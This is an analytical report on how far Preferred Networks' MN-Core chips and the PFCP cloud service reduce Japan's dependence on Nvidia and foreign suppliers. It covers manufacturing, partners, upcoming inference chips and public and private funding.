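In November 2026, MangoBoost agreed with PFN to study how the planned MN-Core L chips could work alongside GPUs, first in simulation and then on sample hardware, so its membership isn't evidence of demand for PFCP. PFN wants more partners abroad, but PFCP's terms would have to change before those partners' overseas staff could use the service.

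## How independent of Nvidia and foreign suppliers it is

Customers who move to PFCP no longer need Nvidia's GPUs or CUDA, but they still depend on foreign companies. PFN designs the chip and writes the compiler in Japan, and a Japanese joint venture runs the service. A Taiwanese company manufactures the chip, and American companies, including Nvidia, supply much of the rest of the server.

### Who supplies each part

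The countries in the table are where the suppliers are based, which is not always where they make the part.

| Layer | Supplier | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | PFN, with Kobe University | Japan |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Memory on the board | Unknown | Unknown |
| Server CPUs | Intel | United States |
| Network cards | Nvidia | United States |
| Server chassis | Supermicro, jointly with PFN | United States and Japan |
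| Data centre (planned site) | MC Digital Realty | Japan and United States |
| Operator | PFCI | Japan |
| Compiler and runtime (MLSDK) | PFN | Japan |
| PyTorch, ONNX and Kubernetes | Open-source projects | International |

The platform's independence depends most on who manufactures its chips. Preferred Networks' specification lists MN-Core 2's process as N7, the 7-nanometre process of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC also makes the A100 and H100 for Nvidia, which has no chip factories of its own. An earthquake or blockade that stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan would cut off new MN-Core 2 boards and new Nvidia GPUs at the same time. TSMC has a factory in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, but opened it to make chips on older processes.

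PFN had foreign help with the first MN-Core's design as well. Many companies hire a contractor to prepare a chip design for a particular factory. Alchip Technologies, a Taipei company that does this work, helped PFN and Kobe University complete the chip, according to SemiWiki's *PFN’s MN-3 ranked in 1st place of Green500*. PFN does not appear to have named a contractor for MN-Core 2.

The memory on the board is probably foreign too. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM, although Micron has a factory in Hiroshima.

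The servers depend on Intel's CPUs, because MN-Core 2 gets all its instructions from the server's CPU. Preferred Networks could probably switch to another maker, but the obvious alternative, AMD, is also American. Nvidia's network cards are easier to replace, since they use Ethernet, a standard that many companies support. Preferred Networks says the chassis comes from a joint project with Supermicro, a Californian server maker.

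PFCI's founders chose a data centre run by MC Digital Realty, a joint venture between Mitsubishi Corporation and the American company Digital Realty. The building is in Japan, so its part-foreign ownership is a smaller risk than relying on foreign chip manufacturers.

PFCP differs most from a GPU cloud in its software. Nvidia owns CUDA and decides who may use it and on what terms. PFN owns MLSDK, and the foreign software underneath is mostly open source, so PFN can keep using the copies it already has.

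### PFN's own GPUs

PFN still runs its own GPU cluster. *The Making of AI Chips*, which two PFN engineers presented at Kyoto University in May 2026, describes the company as developing everything from chips to language models (Nakamura and Kawata, 2026). This could suggest that PFN trains its PLaMo models on MN-Core.

PFN probably trained at least the largest of its PLaMo models on GPUs. Training commonly needs 16 bytes per parameter, so PLaMo-100B, a 2024 model with 100 billion parameters, would take up about 1.6 TB. That would fill the memory of 100 MN-Core 2 boards if each has 16 GB, and intermediate results would need more. Nakamura and Kawata included language-model training among the applications PFN has ported to MN-Core, but did not mention PLaMo. A buyer who wants to train a language model on PFCP should ask PFN which models it has trained on MN-Core 2 and how large they were.

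### The agreement with Rapidus

PFN plans to have MN-Core chips made in Japan. In January 2025, it reached a basic agreement with the cloud company SAKURA internet and Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to manufacture the most advanced chips. According to *PFN, Rapidus and SAKURA internet Reach Basic Agreement toward Japan-Made AI Infrastructure*, PFN would design a new MN-Core chip, Rapidus would manufacture it and SAKURA internet would contribute its experience of running cloud services for generative AI. The partners planned to supply the resulting systems to data centres in Japan. They argued that Japan needs its own supply because of rising electricity use and geopolitical risks to chip imports.

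The agreement specified no chip model, date or sum of money. None of the three companies appears to have announced an order or a prototype since. The plan may still go ahead, because PFN is working on a third-generation chip and has not named a foundry for it.

PFN already had a foreign option, as Samsung (2024) had announced six months earlier that it would make and package AI accelerators for PFN using its 2-nanometre process. Gaonchips, a South Korean design contractor, was to develop the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry to build 2nm processors with HBM for Japanese AI firm*. Samsung's packaging places memory beside the processor, whereas PFN's L series stacks it on top, so the Samsung chip may be a separate product.

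Other companies have made firmer commitments to Japanese factories. According to project summaries published by Japan's economy ministry, METI (2026), Fujitsu plans to use a domestic factory for a processor that runs AI agents. IBM Japan plans to use Japanese manufacturing and packaging for a 2-nanometre AI accelerator, with IBM's American research division doing part of the work. Japan would therefore have less control over the accelerator's design than it has over that of MN-Core 2, which was designed in Japan but is made abroad.

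### The move to inference chips

PFN's next chip, MN-Core L1000, is meant to ease the memory bottleneck in running generative AI models. It stacks DRAM directly on the processor, which shortens the distance data travels and allows far more connections between the two.

According to 日本時事新聞, PFN's provisional figures for L1000 are 128 GB of memory and more than 40 TB per second of bandwidth, about 12 times the H100's. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB at 8 bits per parameter, and either chip must read all of it to generate each token. That would take about 1.75 milliseconds on L1000 and 21 on the H100, limiting a single conversation to roughly 570 and 48 tokens per second, respectively. The difference in running costs would be smaller, because a GPU can read the parameters once and use them for many conversations at the same time. Nvidia's newer GPUs also have more bandwidth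 than the H100.

When Preferred Networks announced L1000 in November 2024, it was aiming for 2026, but now expects to start supplying the chip in 2027. L2000, which should have at least twice L1000's bandwidth, has also been delayed. Nakamura and Kawata still showed a 2027 launch in May 2026, but by November PFN's product roadmap listed it for 2028.

L2000 also involves more foreign help. SEMIFIVE (2026), a South Korean chip-design company, announced in November that it would develop the series with PFN. The processor part will use Samsung Foundry's technology, and 日本時事新聞 lists SEMIFIVE as PFN's partner for both design and volume production. The companies plan to finish the design and hand it over for manufacture between January and March 2027.

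PFN will have to compete for factory space. SEMIFIVE is already producing an AI chip for HyperAccel, another customer, on Samsung's 4-nanometre line in Pyeongtaek, South Korea. *SEMIFIVE begins HyperAccel chip production on Samsung 4nm as capacity tightens* (Wang, 2026) reported that the line was running at full capacity in September 2026. L2000 may use a different process, but a small customer has little power to get more chips quickly from a busy foundry.

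Moving from TSMC to Samsung would improve security by making PFN less dependent on Taiwan, but it would not make the chip more Japanese. Calling the L2000 "domestic" would mean that PFN conceived and partly designed it, with a South Korean partner involved in both design and production.

### What this means for programs on MN-Core 2

The turn to inference is awkward for customers who train models on PFCP. *MN-Core 2* (Makino, 2024) reports that PFN was already developing separate processors for training and for language-model inference in 2024, but only the inference chips have a launch date. In a 2023 summary of a government-funded project, PFN planned a more efficient accelerator for 2026, made on a process of 5 nanometres or smaller. Nomura's March 2026 roadmap shows a third-generation flagship alongside the L series, but the May roadmap still gives no launch date for the next training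 chip. A customer who ports a training program now may be on MN-Core 2 for years while GPUs keep improving.

Customers who run trained models have a clearer upgrade path, but they may have to redo some of their porting work. Unlike MN-Core 2, L1000 divides its main memory into tiles and pairs each tile with a processing element, so the compiler will have to place data differently.

Nakamura and Kawata describe how PFN ports its own programs, which gives an idea of what a customer might lose. When the compiler cannot find a valid plan for a program, the engineers fix the compiler, rewrite the Python code or add hints that specify how to spread an array over the chip. They may also change the algorithm to suit the hardware. Rewritten Python has a good chance of working on L1000 if PFN supports the chip in MLSDK, but hints for MN-Core 2's layout probably won't help there.

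PFCI does not appear to have announced whether PFCP will offer L1000. Before starting a large porting project, a customer should ask PFCI about this and about how long it will keep its MN-Core 2 servers.

PFN does not expect the L series to replace GPUs everywhere, and its evaluation with MangoBoost covers ways to split inference between the two. A sensible division would have GPUs process the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and L chips generate the answer, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth, though PFN has not said it will divide the work this way. The KV cache, the model's stored calculations about the conversation so far, grows with every token and may have to move between machines, so a slow network could cancel out the benefit of fast memory. Such a system could need fewer GPUs per user, but its operator would still have to buy some.

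### Where Japanese public money goes

Japan's main subsidy for AI clouds has helped companies buy Nvidia GPUs. Under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, the government can help pay for a secure supply of goods and services that it designates as necessary to the country, including cloud computing. In April 2024, the economy ministry approved up to 72.5 billion yen (about 480 million dollars at 150 yen to the dollar) for five companies: SAKURA internet, KDDI, GMO Internet, Highreso and Rutilea. SAKURA internet's share was up to 50.1 billion yen. SoftBank received separate support.

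All six were building their services with Nvidia hardware, according to NVIDIA (2024). SAKURA internet, which is also PFN's partner in the Rapidus agreement, planned to offer about 10,800 GPUs. Highreso planned 1,600 across two data centres, and Rutilea more than 1,000. It is unclear how much of the subsidy paid for GPUs, which are usually the largest expense, because a data centre also needs buildings, power and networks.

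This policy gives Japan more computing power quickly, in data centres that Japanese companies control. It also ties those companies more closely to Nvidia, because their customers will write more software for its GPUs.

PFN's public funding has been for research. Abe, Chubachi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *PLaMo-100B* that NEDO, the state agency behind the cooling testbed, also subsidised the project that produced the model. In October 2026, NEDO chose PFN and the American chip company Tenstorrent for a five-year project on processors for both training and inference. Preferred Networks' *PFN and Tenstorrent Selected for NEDO Project* (2026) does not give the size of the award.

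The project will combine several small chips, called chiplets, in one package and move data with light as well as electrical signals. PFN will develop AI chiplets with stacked memory, while Tenstorrent will develop the CPU chiplets, which would do the job that Intel's processors do in PFCP's servers. Tenstorrent is based in California, so Japan would still rely on an American CPU supplier. However, the CPU will use an open architecture, which makes it easier for another company to design a compatible replacement. Tenstorrent's Japanese subsidiary will also do some of the design work, so some of the expertise would stay in Japan.

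Japan's defence procurement agency is funding L2000's development from fiscal 2024 to 2028 through a research programme for security technology, according to 日本時事新聞. The chip relies on a South Korean foundry's technology.

There appears to be no record of a public grant to PFCI or for PFCP's servers. The service benefits indirectly from public funding for PFN's chip and cooling research, but it has nothing comparable to the support SAKURA internet received for GPUs.

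### Private money for the next chips

Preferred Networks (PFN) is also raising private money from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which agreed in an August 2026 alliance to invest 10 billion yen (about 67 million dollars) in new PFN shares. The investment is subject to approval by PFN's shareholders and other procedures. PFN plans to use the partnership to develop AI for machines in infrastructure and national security. The two companies argue that Japan should keep AI technology, data and operating knowledge at home so that it can continue using AI whatever happens abroad. They have not earmarked any of the money for PFCP.

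According to Preferred Networks (PFN), the financial group SBI Holdings formed an alliance with it in August 2024 to support its next AI chips. A stock market listing could also raise money. Hsiao (2026), in *Preferred Networks eyes an IPO*, reported in September that PFN was considering one because its main expense is now manufacturing chips in volume rather than designing them.

PFN's independence also depends partly on how many chips it sells. Designing a chip and preparing a factory to make it involve large fixed costs, so each chip is cheaper when a company sells many. A company that orders more chips also has more bargaining power with a foundry. PFN needs customers to reach that scale, but many potential customers will first want low prices and a reliable supply.

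### How much protection it gives

Toru Nishikawa, then PFN's chief executive, told Asia Business Outlook that the company started designing chips partly to reduce the risk of not being able to buy them. Designing its own chips protects PFN best against a shortage of Nvidia GPUs or a steep rise in their price. PFN can order its own chips from a foundry without waiting for Nvidia, and PFCP's existing servers would keep running if Nvidia stopped selling to Japan.

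Owning the design also lets PFN change manufacturers, which a company that only buys GPUs cannot do. The change is slow because engineers have to adapt the design to the new factory's process and test it again. Japan's investment in the foundry Rapidus makes chip design skills more valuable, because without Japanese chip designers as customers, a Japanese foundry would depend on foreign ones.

PFCP gives much less protection if Taiwan is cut off or the United States restricts exports. In 2020, the US government used its control over American chipmaking technology to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Japan is a close American ally and an unlikely target, but designing its own chips would not exempt it from such a rule. The servers' CPUs and network cards also come from American companies.

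The service is also too small to replace Japan's GPU clouds. Even the research testbed has only 256 boards, while SAKURA internet alone planned 10,800 GPUs. In an emergency, PFCP could keep a few important programs running if their owners had already ported them. To take over more of the country's AI work, it would need thousands of new boards from the same Taiwanese foundry that supplies Nvidia.
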